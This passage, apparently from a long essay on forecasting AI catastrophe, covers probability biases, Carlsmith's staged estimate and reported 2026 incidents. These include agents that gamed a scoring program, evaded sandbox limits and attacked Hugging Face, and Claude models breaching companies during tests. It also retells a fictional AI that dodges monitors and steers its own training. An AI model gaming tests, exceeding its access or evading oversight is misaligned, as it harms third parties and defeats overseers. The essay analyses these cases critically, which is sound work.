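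Resemblance can also mislead people without any causal link. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) recounts the most famous of these experiments, in which students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations as a student. Eighty-nine percent of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. But when Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. A reader who already has a picture of an AI catastrophe may judge a scenario by how well it matches that picture, so adding a familiar detail may make the scenario seem more probable.

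One objection is that people may read "suspend relations" as "suspend relations without an invasion". Yudkowsky answers in *Conjunction Fallacy* that each group of forecasters saw only one of the two statements, so the group that saw "suspend relations" had no reason to read it that way. People might also understand the word "probable" differently from statisticians, but they still make the mistake when nobody uses the word. In another experiment, 125 students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of die rolls. Sixty-five percent chose a sequence that added one roll to the start of another sequence on offer, so it could win only if the shorter one did.

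But the Istanbul experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. The mention of an invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked, in which case the first group's estimate was too low. Likewise, someone whose estimate rises after she reads a takeover scenario may have learned about a new cause, or may only have enjoyed the story.

Detail also affects what people will pay for protection. Yudkowsky describes a 1993 experiment in which groups of business students who were due to visit Bangkok said how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, another offered $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third offered $7.44 for the entire trip. He also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios"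 while neglecting emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

Detailed reassurances can mislead in the same way. If somebody argues that AI will be safe because a treaty will hold, inspectors will find every large datacentre, and companies will report their accidents, each detail makes the plan sound more solid. But if safety depends on all three, it is less probable than the least probable of them.

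### Named paths and "other"

Any scenario competes with possibilities that nobody has described. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If *s*(H) is the support a person can find for a hypothesis H, and *s*(A) the support she can find for the alternative A, then:

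judged probability of H = *s*(H) / (*s*(H) + *s*(A))

People usually find more support for a category when it is unpacked, or divided into named cases. Suppose a reader compares a film-like takeover with "some other catastrophe", finds 10 units of support for each, and gives the takeover a probability of 50 percent. Somebody then replaces "some other catastrophe" with a war, an engineered pathogen, gradual disempowerment and anything else. She finds 6 units of support for each of these four, or 24 in all, so the takeover's probability falls to 10/34, about 29 percent, even though she has learned nothing new about takeovers.

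Doctors also judge a group of possibilities more likely when more of them are named. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 59 hospital doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100 percent between two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50 percent. The others had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got 31 percent from the first group and 16 percent from the second.

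The longer list may not have given better answers. In another test by Redelmeier and colleagues, naming a possibility led people to overestimate its probability. Fifty-two expert physicians read about a man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 164 percent, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

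A list that consists of "robot uprising", "rogue supercomputer" and "other" therefore makes the two film plots seem more likely than they are. For the same reason, the AI researchers who gave "other" scenarios 20 percent in the 2020 survey may have given them too little, since the survey named five specific scenarios but did not divide "other" into its possibilities. But someone who divides "other" into thirty exotic catastrophes may find a little support for each and overestimate their total probability.

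The theory implies that the judged probabilities of two opposite outcomes should add up to 100 percent, and they nearly did when Redelmeier and colleagues tested this with medical students. But in the experiments in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums both above and below 100 percent.

### Eight steps or ten paths

Suppose a thriller about AI needs eight steps, and each has an 80 percent probability once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole plot is 0.8 multiplied by itself eight times:

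0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or about 17 percent

Now suppose there are also ten dull failure paths, each with a probability of 2 percent. They are independent, which means that whether one happens does not affect the probability of the others. The probability that none of them happens is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent, so the probability of at least one is about 18 percent. That is slightly higher than the probability of the thriller, even though each dull path is only about an eighth as probable.

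Yudkowsky notes that without a calculation, people tend to overestimate the probability that seven events will all happen when each is 90 percent likely, and to underestimate the probability that at least one of seven will happen when each is 10 percent likely. If the events are independent, the correct probabilities are about 48 and 52 percent.

Multiplying the thriller's eight estimates of 80 percent to get 17 percent is correct if they are conditional probabilities, each assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. But people often estimate each step separately, and then the plot's probability depends on how the steps are related. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, each step fails in 200. If all eight steps fail in the same 200 worlds, the plot succeeds in the other 800, so its probability is 80 percent. If the failures overlap as little as possible, five steps are enough for every world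 to contain a failure, and the probability is zero.

A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose that in half the worlds, the companies and governments that deal with AI are careless, and each step has a probability of 98 percent. In the other half they are careful, and each step has a probability of 62 percent. Each step still averages 80 percent, but the whole plot has a probability of about 85 percent in the careless worlds and 2 percent in the careful ones, or about 44 percent overall. A company that skips its safety tests probably also ignores warnings, so some dependence of this kind seems likely. One step can also make the next less probable, as when a blackout caused by AI leads regulators to act.

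A long list of dull paths can exaggerate a risk as easily as a long list of steps can understate it. The chance that at least one of the ten paths happens is 20 percent if no two can happen together, but 2 percent if they all happen together or not at all. The 2 percent for each path is also an assumption. Few people feel comfortable writing down 0.2 percent, but if that were the right figure for each path, the ten together would come to only about 2 percent.

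### Too many stages

Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's stages can also produce an estimate that is far too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his account, which names three problems. People fail to use conditional probabilities, or don't update far enough when they imagine that the earlier stages happened. They overlook other ways to reach a stage. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding enough stages can make almost anything look impossible.

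Small errors at each stage can produce a large error in the total. If the right conditional probability for each of eight stages is 90 percent, the total is about 43 percent. If a cautious estimator uses 80 percent for each stage instead, she gets about 17 percent.

Yudkowsky's example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump and the voters after seeing Trump win the earlier ones. Similarly, someone estimating the chance that people could stop a misaligned AI after it has caused a trillion dollars of damage has to imagine a world where people have already failed to prevent that damage, and ask why they failed.

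Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own post about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities and could find no other realistic route to revival. He wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the probability had been high enough, so he wasn't looking for reasons to say no. He agrees that it is very hard to imagine the earlier stages having happened. But he points out that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will get through each stage of a sale, and says they do much better this way than by guessing the total.

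The dispute has continued in arguments about AI catastrophe. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims, with 75 percent confidence, that multiplying the probabilities of stages gives systematically low answers, and uses AI takeover as an example. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* criticizes a blogger who divided the argument for doom into five stages and reached a low number. It notes that five stages at 90 percent each give only 59 percent, and five at 80 percent give about 33 percent. But 59 percent is the right answer if all five stages are necessary and each has a conditional probability of 90 percent. To show that the blogger's result is too low, a critic has to find a stage that isn't necessary, or one whose probability should be higher.

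Yudkowsky's warnings against the conjunction fallacy and the multiple-stage fallacy are compatible. People tend to overestimate a story's probability when they judge it as a whole, and may underestimate it when they break the story into stages and multiply the probabilities. You can't tell from either warning alone whether a particular estimate is too high or too low. Kaufman asked for more examples of staged forecasts that had succeeded or failed, which would be better evidence than Yudkowsky's two.

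### Carlsmith's 5 percent

The best-known staged estimate of AI risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The estimate covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks such as hacking or military strategy, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how power would help them. Carlsmith gave each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

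| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
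| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published this in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the premises. Raising the first five premises to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46 percent would double the result, even though none of these is more than 11 points above the original.

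In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but thinks that number is much too low. He also thinks it more natural to see the risk as a disjunction, with several separate ways for things to go wrong. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, another critic guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was the main difference between Carlsmith's method and their own. The critic also worried that people in the effective altruism movement, which included many of Carlsmith's readers, tended to publish numbers that were too low.

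Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He lists the same biases and accepts that his figure is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. He would add a percentage point or two for cases such as somebody building the system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. But he replies that using few premises, or guessing the probability of the conclusion directly, can make necessary conditions easy to overlook. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. He concedes that this is a weak test, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six; somebody who had never seen them would provide a better one.

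Carlsmith has other doubts that could lower his estimate. He felt he was describing "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also notes that he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues, who tend to be worried about it already.

Carlsmith's later revision fits the complaint that his first figure was too low, but it doesn't show that multiplying the probabilities was the cause. He may have changed his mind about how fast AI was improving. Uncertainty about the premises affects the result more than the number of stages does. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent.

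### A procedure

Someone estimating a scenario's probability should first write down its core claim without the details. For the race ending of *AI 2027*, the core claim might be "Before 2040, AI systems with goals nobody intended gain control that people can't take back." This leaves out the Chinese spies, the 6–4 vote, the sham treaty and the biological weapons. Something is a detail if the catastrophe could still happen without it.

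A forecaster should estimate the core claim before she reads the full story, or ask someone who hasn't read it. Estimating how many imagined worlds out of 100 the claim comes true in is probably better than choosing a percentage directly, because Tversky and Koehler found that breaking an event into specific cases distorts judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability. She can make one estimate of the whole claim and another by multiplying the probabilities of three or four stages, each conditional on the ones before it. If the first estimate is 10 percent and the second is 3 percent, she should look for the stage that explains the difference before she considers averaging them. She should also estimate the competing outcomes in about the same amount of detail, as Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to do, so that the takeover isn't the only outcome described.

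Suppose she settles on 6 percent for the core claim. The details then illustrate how it could come true. If the story has five details, and each has an even chance of being right given the core claim and the other details, the probability of the story exactly as written is 6 percent divided by 32, or about 0.2 percent. It would therefore be a mistake to quote 6 percent as the probability of the story. A critic who proves that no spies will steal the model refutes the story but may barely change the probability of the core claim.

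The total for all catastrophes also needs a catch-all, which is probability kept for failure paths that nobody has yet described. One way to set it is for two people to list paths separately. Suppose one lists 12, the other lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's paths, so she probably found about half of all paths, which suggests a total of 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4, or a fifth of the total, are missing. (Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.) If the listed paths have a combined probability of 8 percent and the missing fifth accounts for a fifth of the total probability, the total is 10 percent and the catch-all is 2 percent.

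This is only a rough guide, because missing paths may be more or less probable than listed ones. Two people who know the same films will also tend to think of the same paths, which makes their lists look more complete than they are, so the catch-all should probably be somewhat larger than the calculated figure. There should be only one catch-all, however. Kaufman's first attempt at the cryonics estimate had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure.

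When somebody describes a new path, its probability should come out of the catch-all first. The total should rise only if the new path is more probable than the estimator had allowed for. Otherwise every new scenario would increase the total, and writers could raise it just by inventing more scenarios.

Finally, she should read the full story, estimate the core claim's probability again and compare the two numbers. If the second is higher, she should be able to name the fact or argument that raised it, such as a cause she hadn't considered. If she can't, the story may have raised her estimate only by making her imagine the event, as in the election and football experiments, and she should go back to the first number. She should also go back to it if the second is lower because the story reminded her of *The Terminator*.

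An organisation with enough readers can repeat the Istanbul experiment on its own scenario by giving half of them only the core claim and the other half the complete story, then asking each group how probable its version is. If the second group gives the higher probability, at least one group is wrong. The organisation should then ask the first group what causes it considered. If that group overlooked an important cause, its estimate was probably too low, and if it didn't, the details probably misled the second group.

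## Checking a scenario against the AI incidents of 2026

Kahn and Wiener recommended scenarios as artificial case histories for subjects that have few real ones. As of October 2026, AI has several real ones, including a break-in at an AI company by about 700 agents and a mistaken intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. None was a catastrophe, but because they happened, they are better evidence than any film or scenario.

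To check a scenario against the incidents, a writer first describes each incident under the same five headings as the film plots: the number of systems, their motive, the speed, the visibility and the ending. She then looks for an incident that resembles each step of her scenario. A match shows that the step is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the next step would follow. If no incident resembles a step, she needs a reason to keep it. She may well have one, since the systems in her scenario are probably more capable than those of 2026.

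Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and a model's "motive" here means the goal that appears in that text. It is useful evidence of why the model did something, but it may not be the whole explanation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

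About 95 percent of the agents in this incident were copies of a single research model, so it isn't a clear case of many systems acting together. The agents were somewhat like VIKI in *I, Robot*, one system with many bodies, but they didn't behave like a single mind. Several took turns coordinating the others, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent complaining that another group had ignored its requests to pause. A writer should say whether she is counting models or copies, because a fault in one model can affect every copy at once.

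The motive was much less like a film. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack and sorted their reasons, allowing more than one for each agent:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the program that scored the test, or reach it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or shared computing resources | 66 |
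| Help other agents | 21 |

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. In July, Fortune (2026) had described them as looking for answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also names the search for solutions as a main cause. The accounts differ in emphasis, but in all of them the agents were trying to pass a test.

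Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the answers by a route the rules didn't allow. They expected the scoring program to notice this and fail them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have handed in the answers before it began.

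The agents' behaviour was still harmful. METR found that they joined the attack despite recognising it as unethical and outside their task. This is misalignment, even though it didn't require them to hate anyone.

The agents' behavior also fits instrumental convergence only in part. They collected access and credentials that might be useful for almost any purpose. But some of them volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others, whereas HAL and Skynet fight to stay switched on. When Hugging Face cut off the intruders, one agent found its access gone and wrote that it would wait.

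METR's evidence has limits, and its investigators state most of them. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions in advance, and could remove confidential information from the report. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises, which wasn't long enough to read all of the more than one thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of that work to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They worry that it described the agents too charitably. They also had no time to check the table of motives carefully.

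### Two months of warnings

The attack itself was as fast as one in a film. The agents found a way into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July and had spread widely through them by the next morning. The events that led to it took much longer. OpenAI traces the first message between agents to 12 May, and one of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month.

On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in a service that OpenAI's researchers shared. The security team closed one gap and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. The tests resumed, and within about a day the agents had a new board. OpenAI says the people leading the response hadn't understood that agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

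Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and it took another day to connect the alarm to the attack. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

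A writer can use this sequence directly. OpenAI responded to the outage by repairing the service, but missed the underlying cause. In the scenario about AI agents that maintain electricity grids, regulators might likewise investigate the first blackout, order a sensible repair, and let the same agents carry on. This doesn't require anyone to be stupid, and it is more believable than having the regulators ignore every warning until it is too late, as people do in many stories.

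The incident ended less dramatically than a film would. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's network and gained control of a research cluster on 19 July, the same day the alarm went off. OpenAI afterwards locked away the research model, delayed its largest training runs and put more computing power into monitoring.

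### Three breaches at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of 141,006 runs were affected.

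The tests in this case had a faulty setup. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* (Mexico Business News) reports that the models mistook the real systems for part of a simulated exercise. That mistake may not excuse all three models equally. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, notes that the models behaved differently from each other once there was evidence that the targets were real. A scenario could branch at this point, with one system stopping and another carrying on.

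The earliest breach dated from April, and Anthropic found all three by 24 July, a day after it began looking. It suspended its cybersecurity tests and told the organisations on 27 July. Two of the three had not noticed anything, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), whereas a film would have shown someone noticing.

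The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cybersecurity tests. METR mentions that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, citing the institute's report.

### The ship

The last case involved no escape or clever agents. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, and claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

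Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of a report that one source said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, and it misidentified the material. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official report, which made them look like ordinary intelligence. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

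The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted things that embarrassed them, whereas CNN relied on unnamed sources and the Pentagon did not reply to its questions. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used.

If the account is right, the incident closely resembles the version of Critch's flash war in which human officers act on a false report. Trained people believed the machine and began to act, which supports the first half of that scenario. The second half looks slightly less likely because somebody checked in time, but one near miss isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

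| | Usual film plot | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | The ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | One mind, or a united class | About 1,200 agents, mostly copies of one model | Three models in separate tests | One chatbot |
| Motive | Survival, revolt or rule | Passing a test | Completing an exercise | None that anyone has reported |
| Speed | An instant to a few days | A three-day attack after two months of warnings | Months before discovery | Unclear |
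| Visibility | Everybody finds out | OpenAI's alarm came eight days after the attack began | Two of three victims noticed nothing | Hidden until officials checked |
| Ending | One side wins | Most agents stopped, and the victim shut out the rest | Anthropic found the breaches in old records | Officials stopped the boarding |

### Scoring films and quiet scenarios

The films were right on one important point, that machines would act outside the environment where people meant to keep them, and anyone who had dismissed this as a cliché was wrong. The match is only partial, because Ava in *Ex Machina* leaves the house, while OpenAI's agents reached other companies' computers from test runs on OpenAI's computers and could be stopped by ending those runs. The films match the incidents poorly on motive and visibility, and none of the incidents ended with either side winning.

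The quieter scenarios also match the incidents only partly. Christiano's scenario about measurable goals fits the agents' fixation on a score very well, but in it people eventually lose the ability to correct their systems, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic could still correct theirs. The incidents also provide no evidence of companies using up what humans need to live, as they do in Critch's production web.

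Gradual disempowerment can hardly be tested against incidents. An incident has a date, a victim and usually someone who wants to know what went wrong. A slow handover of decisions to AI may have none of these, so a writer who accepts only steps with a matching incident will reject the slow paths first. To check those paths she needs trends, such as the share of intelligence reports that analysts write with a chatbot and the share of those reports that anyone checks.

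*AI 2027* partly matches these incidents. The agents in July treated rules much as its Agent-4 does, but none of the incidents involved anything like Agent-4's secret plan for the next model.

Commentators have drawn different lessons from the same events. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot we get. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) instead focuses on gaps in monitoring and governance.

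These readings are compatible. A large group of agents did what they knew they shouldn't, and better monitoring might have stopped them in May. A full account includes both the agents' behavior, which could get worse as models improve, and the inadequate monitoring, which a company can fix this year.

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer in Cardiff, contrasts the ship incident with Skynet in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust*. He argues that a machine can cause a catastrophe by being wrong when people trust it, and that keeping humans in the loop didn't stop the error from spreading. He also gives an example from 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the batteries' operators accepted a wrong identification. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) had made a similar argument in March, citing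 research in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong.

Thorne is right that this path needs fewer unproven steps than a takeover. He also says that long-term questions about advanced AI deserve attention, which matters because we can learn almost nothing about them from the ship. A chatbot's mistake about cargo isn't evidence against a takeover, nor does the break-in at Hugging Face show that officials check their intelligence.

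### Which incidents people hear about

The public learned of all these cases because somebody looked for them and chose to disclose them. Anthropic's breaches had been in its records since the spring. If OpenAI had said nothing in July, Anthropic might not have searched, and two of the victims would presumably still not know about the breaches. A cluster of incidents in one month can therefore reflect when companies looked more than when their systems misbehaved.

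Which incidents become known also depends on where people look. All the cases except the ship come from cybersecurity tests, in which the model's job is to break into things and the company keeps a full record. A model that gives bad advice in an office leaves less evidence. Thorne reports that CNN's sources consider errors like the one about the ship fairly common in intelligence work, yet only this one, with aircraft in the air, became famous. It would make a good thriller, so good-story bias can favour stories about misplaced trust as well as rebellion.

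Selective reporting could make dramatic incidents seem much more common than they are. Suppose a year has 1,000 incidents, 50 dramatic and 950 dull. If reporters cover 80 percent of the dramatic ones and 4 percent of the dull ones, the public hears of 40 dramatic incidents and 38 dull ones. Just over half of the incidents the public knows about are then dramatic, although the true share is 5 percent. These percentages are invented, and there doesn't seem to be a study that measures the real ones for AI.

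Retelling also adds drama. A source told CNN that the false report almost started a war, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* turned this into almost starting World War III. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Claude "broke out" of its test environment, while Anthropic said it "reached the internet". But companies have a reason to choose mild words, and "misconfigured" puts the blame on the setup instead of the model. It is best to go back to the earliest account and write down who did what, without the verbs chosen by the press or the company.

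Incident databases inherit these problems, so a count of their entries is partly a count of newspaper articles. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three of Anthropic's breaches in one entry, with an AI-written summary. Another entry, OECD's *Deployment of AI-Powered Autonomous Vessels to Track Chinese Ghost Fleets* (2026), lists a *New York Post* article about new ships as a hazard, although nobody had reported any harm.

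People sometimes blame AI for what humans did. After an American missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, critics suspected AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the bombing who say humans were at fault. These sources may want to protect a technology they favour, so their account doesn't settle the matter. But until somebody shows what AI contributed, the strike shouldn't count as an AI incident.

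### How much to change an estimate

Suppose a forecaster gives a 6 percent probability to the core claim that AI systems with unintended goals will gain control that people can't take back. She then learns about the Hugging Face incident. She thinks an incident of this kind had a 90 percent chance of happening by now if the claim is true, and a 60 percent chance if it is false. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, such an incident happens in 54 of the 60 where control is lost and in 564 of the other 940. Her new estimate is 54 out of 618, or about 8.7 percent.

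This change is noticeable but not dramatic, and it depends entirely on the two percentages. Someone who had expected such an incident in almost any future should barely change her estimate. She also shouldn't repeat the calculation for Anthropic's breaches as if they were independent evidence, because the tests were similar and one disclosure led to the search behind the other. Lowenstein Sandler writes that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

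The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence, because nobody had put these systems in charge of a power grid or an army. It would be more reassuring if they had had the means and opportunity to cause one. The companies' responses might make the next incident less likely, or they might only help the companies catch failures that look like the last one.

Later systems may also fail in ways that these cases don't suggest. The agents in July were easy to study once somebody looked, because they caused an outage, left tens of thousands of messages and produced reasoning about cheating that investigators could read. A more capable system might do none of this. No incident from 2026 matches a scenario in which an AI hides its intentions for years, but none would match even if such a system already existed.

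## Reviewing a finished scenario for film conventions

A scenario can contain parts that are there only because films have them, even after its writer has built it from causes, played it out with other people and checked it against real incidents. By then every step feels natural to the writer, so somebody else should do the final review. Six questions cover most of the film conventions, including one from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory.

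| Question | Typical fault | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Does each dramatic feature have a cause? | The machine has a core that a detective can reach | Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, on authors having to decide what happens |
| Does the AI's motive follow from its training or its goal? | The machine wakes up and hates people | The definitions of misalignment and instrumental convergence |
| Is the fight even only because the story needs one? | A vastly superior mind loses to a few heroes | Bostrom's film that nobody makes |
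| Does the rest of the world stand still? | One new invention in an otherwise unchanged world | Brooks's "Hollywood scenarios" |
| Do institutions respond? | A city loses power and nobody investigates | The AI Impacts workshop |
| Would the path survive a different ending? | A step makes sense only if everybody dies | Kokotajlo's complaint that most stories are written backwards |

Brooks aimed his criticism directly at AI forecasts, and the question about institutions generalises an objection that AI Impacts suggested to its workshop participants. The other four questions adapt remarks about stories. Nobody seems to have published these questions as a checklist or tested them. If a scenario fails a question, the reviewer should ask the writer to repair or remove the feature responsible, then check whether the failure path still leads to a catastrophe.

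### Brooks and the unchanged world

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists seven mistakes behind what Brooks considered hysteria about AI. One of them, as Inverse reported, was "Hollywood scenarios". The magazine version, MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, uses the film *Bicentennial Man* as its example. A walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper, because the film-makers added one invention and changed nothing else.

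Brooks thinks that many AI researchers and pundits do the same, especially those who predict that AI will get out of control and kill people. He argues that long before anyone builds an evil superintelligence, there will be less intelligent and less belligerent machines, starting with merely annoying ones and then "really grumpy" ones. People will get used to these machines and change both them and the world, so any challenges won't be sudden.

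This combines the claim that a scenario set in the future has to describe a changed world, which is hard to dispute, with a forecast that nobody will be taken by surprise. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) describes the mistake as "insufficiently weird thinking", which fits the first claim better than the second.

The incidents of 2026 partly support Brooks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were roughly the troublesome early machines he expected, and they arrived before any superintelligence. But people learn from such incidents only if they understand them, and OpenAI missed two months of warnings. Brooks also assumes that each machine in his sequence shows how belligerent it is. If one hides its intentions, people may learn the wrong lesson from its good behaviour.

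A reviewer can use Brooks's question without accepting his view of how fast AI is progressing. In the same essay he wrote that programs able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had "no chance" of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. He was right about those programs, but a free chatbot can now answer the question.

### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). The second of the book's three parts, a story called "One Extinction Scenario", is a good test case because Yudkowsky and Soares have explained many of their choices, and because Yudkowsky wrote the 2007 essay against reasoning from fiction.

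The story begins in the near future, when a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable (SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Sable is unusual in three ways. It has a long-term memory, it gets better the more machines it runs on, and it does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words. AI in Context documents these features with quotations in a comparison of the book with its own video version.

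Galvanic gives Sable a large set of mathematics problems and runs it for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors. In that time Sable has over a trillion thoughts, which would take a person 14,000 years to think if each were equivalent to one English word. Galvanic has half a dozen clever tricks for stopping its models from escaping, and has tested them on earlier models. But as Sable works out better ways to think, its thoughts turn into something like a new language, and the trick that should raise the alarm doesn't work on that language.

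Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers the next day, so while it solves a few of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its future copies to have, so that the training strengthens both. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved conjecture, but this would attract too much attention. Later, Galvanic makes a smaller model from Sable, and copies of Sable break into the company's systems to replace it with one that suits Sable's purposes. Sable also builds an obedient version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. A global pandemic follows, in several waves. In the final chapter, a superintelligence pushes its technology to the limits of physics, and humanity does not survive.

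### What the story is meant to show

*Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, says that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Yudkowsky and Soares know that a few plausible-looking choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely. They claim that the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it.

It can be reasonable to predict an outcome without predicting the route to it. Nobody can predict the route of a falling leaf, but it will end up on the ground, because gravity acts on it wherever it goes. Establishing this requires an explanation of gravity. A story about one leaf isn't enough, and neither are ten stories if the same person chose them all. For Sable, the explanation is supposed to be in Part I of the book, and *Why did you pick this setup?* says that the arguments there "ultimately carry the case". It also says that the setup is "plausible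 and easy to write", and that readers would find the real future less believable because it would contain so many strange details.

Reviewers have objected to this division of labour. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that readers would expect evidence from a book with this title, but instead get vague theoretical arguments, parables and a whole part of fiction. Mechanize is right that Sable isn't evidence, but Yudkowsky and Soares could agree, so the real dispute is about Part I. Jakub Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), also places the weakness in the argument rather than the fiction. Even a sympathetic *Book Review* on GreaterWrong would add "probably" before "dies" in the book's title.

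### Putting the six questions to Sable

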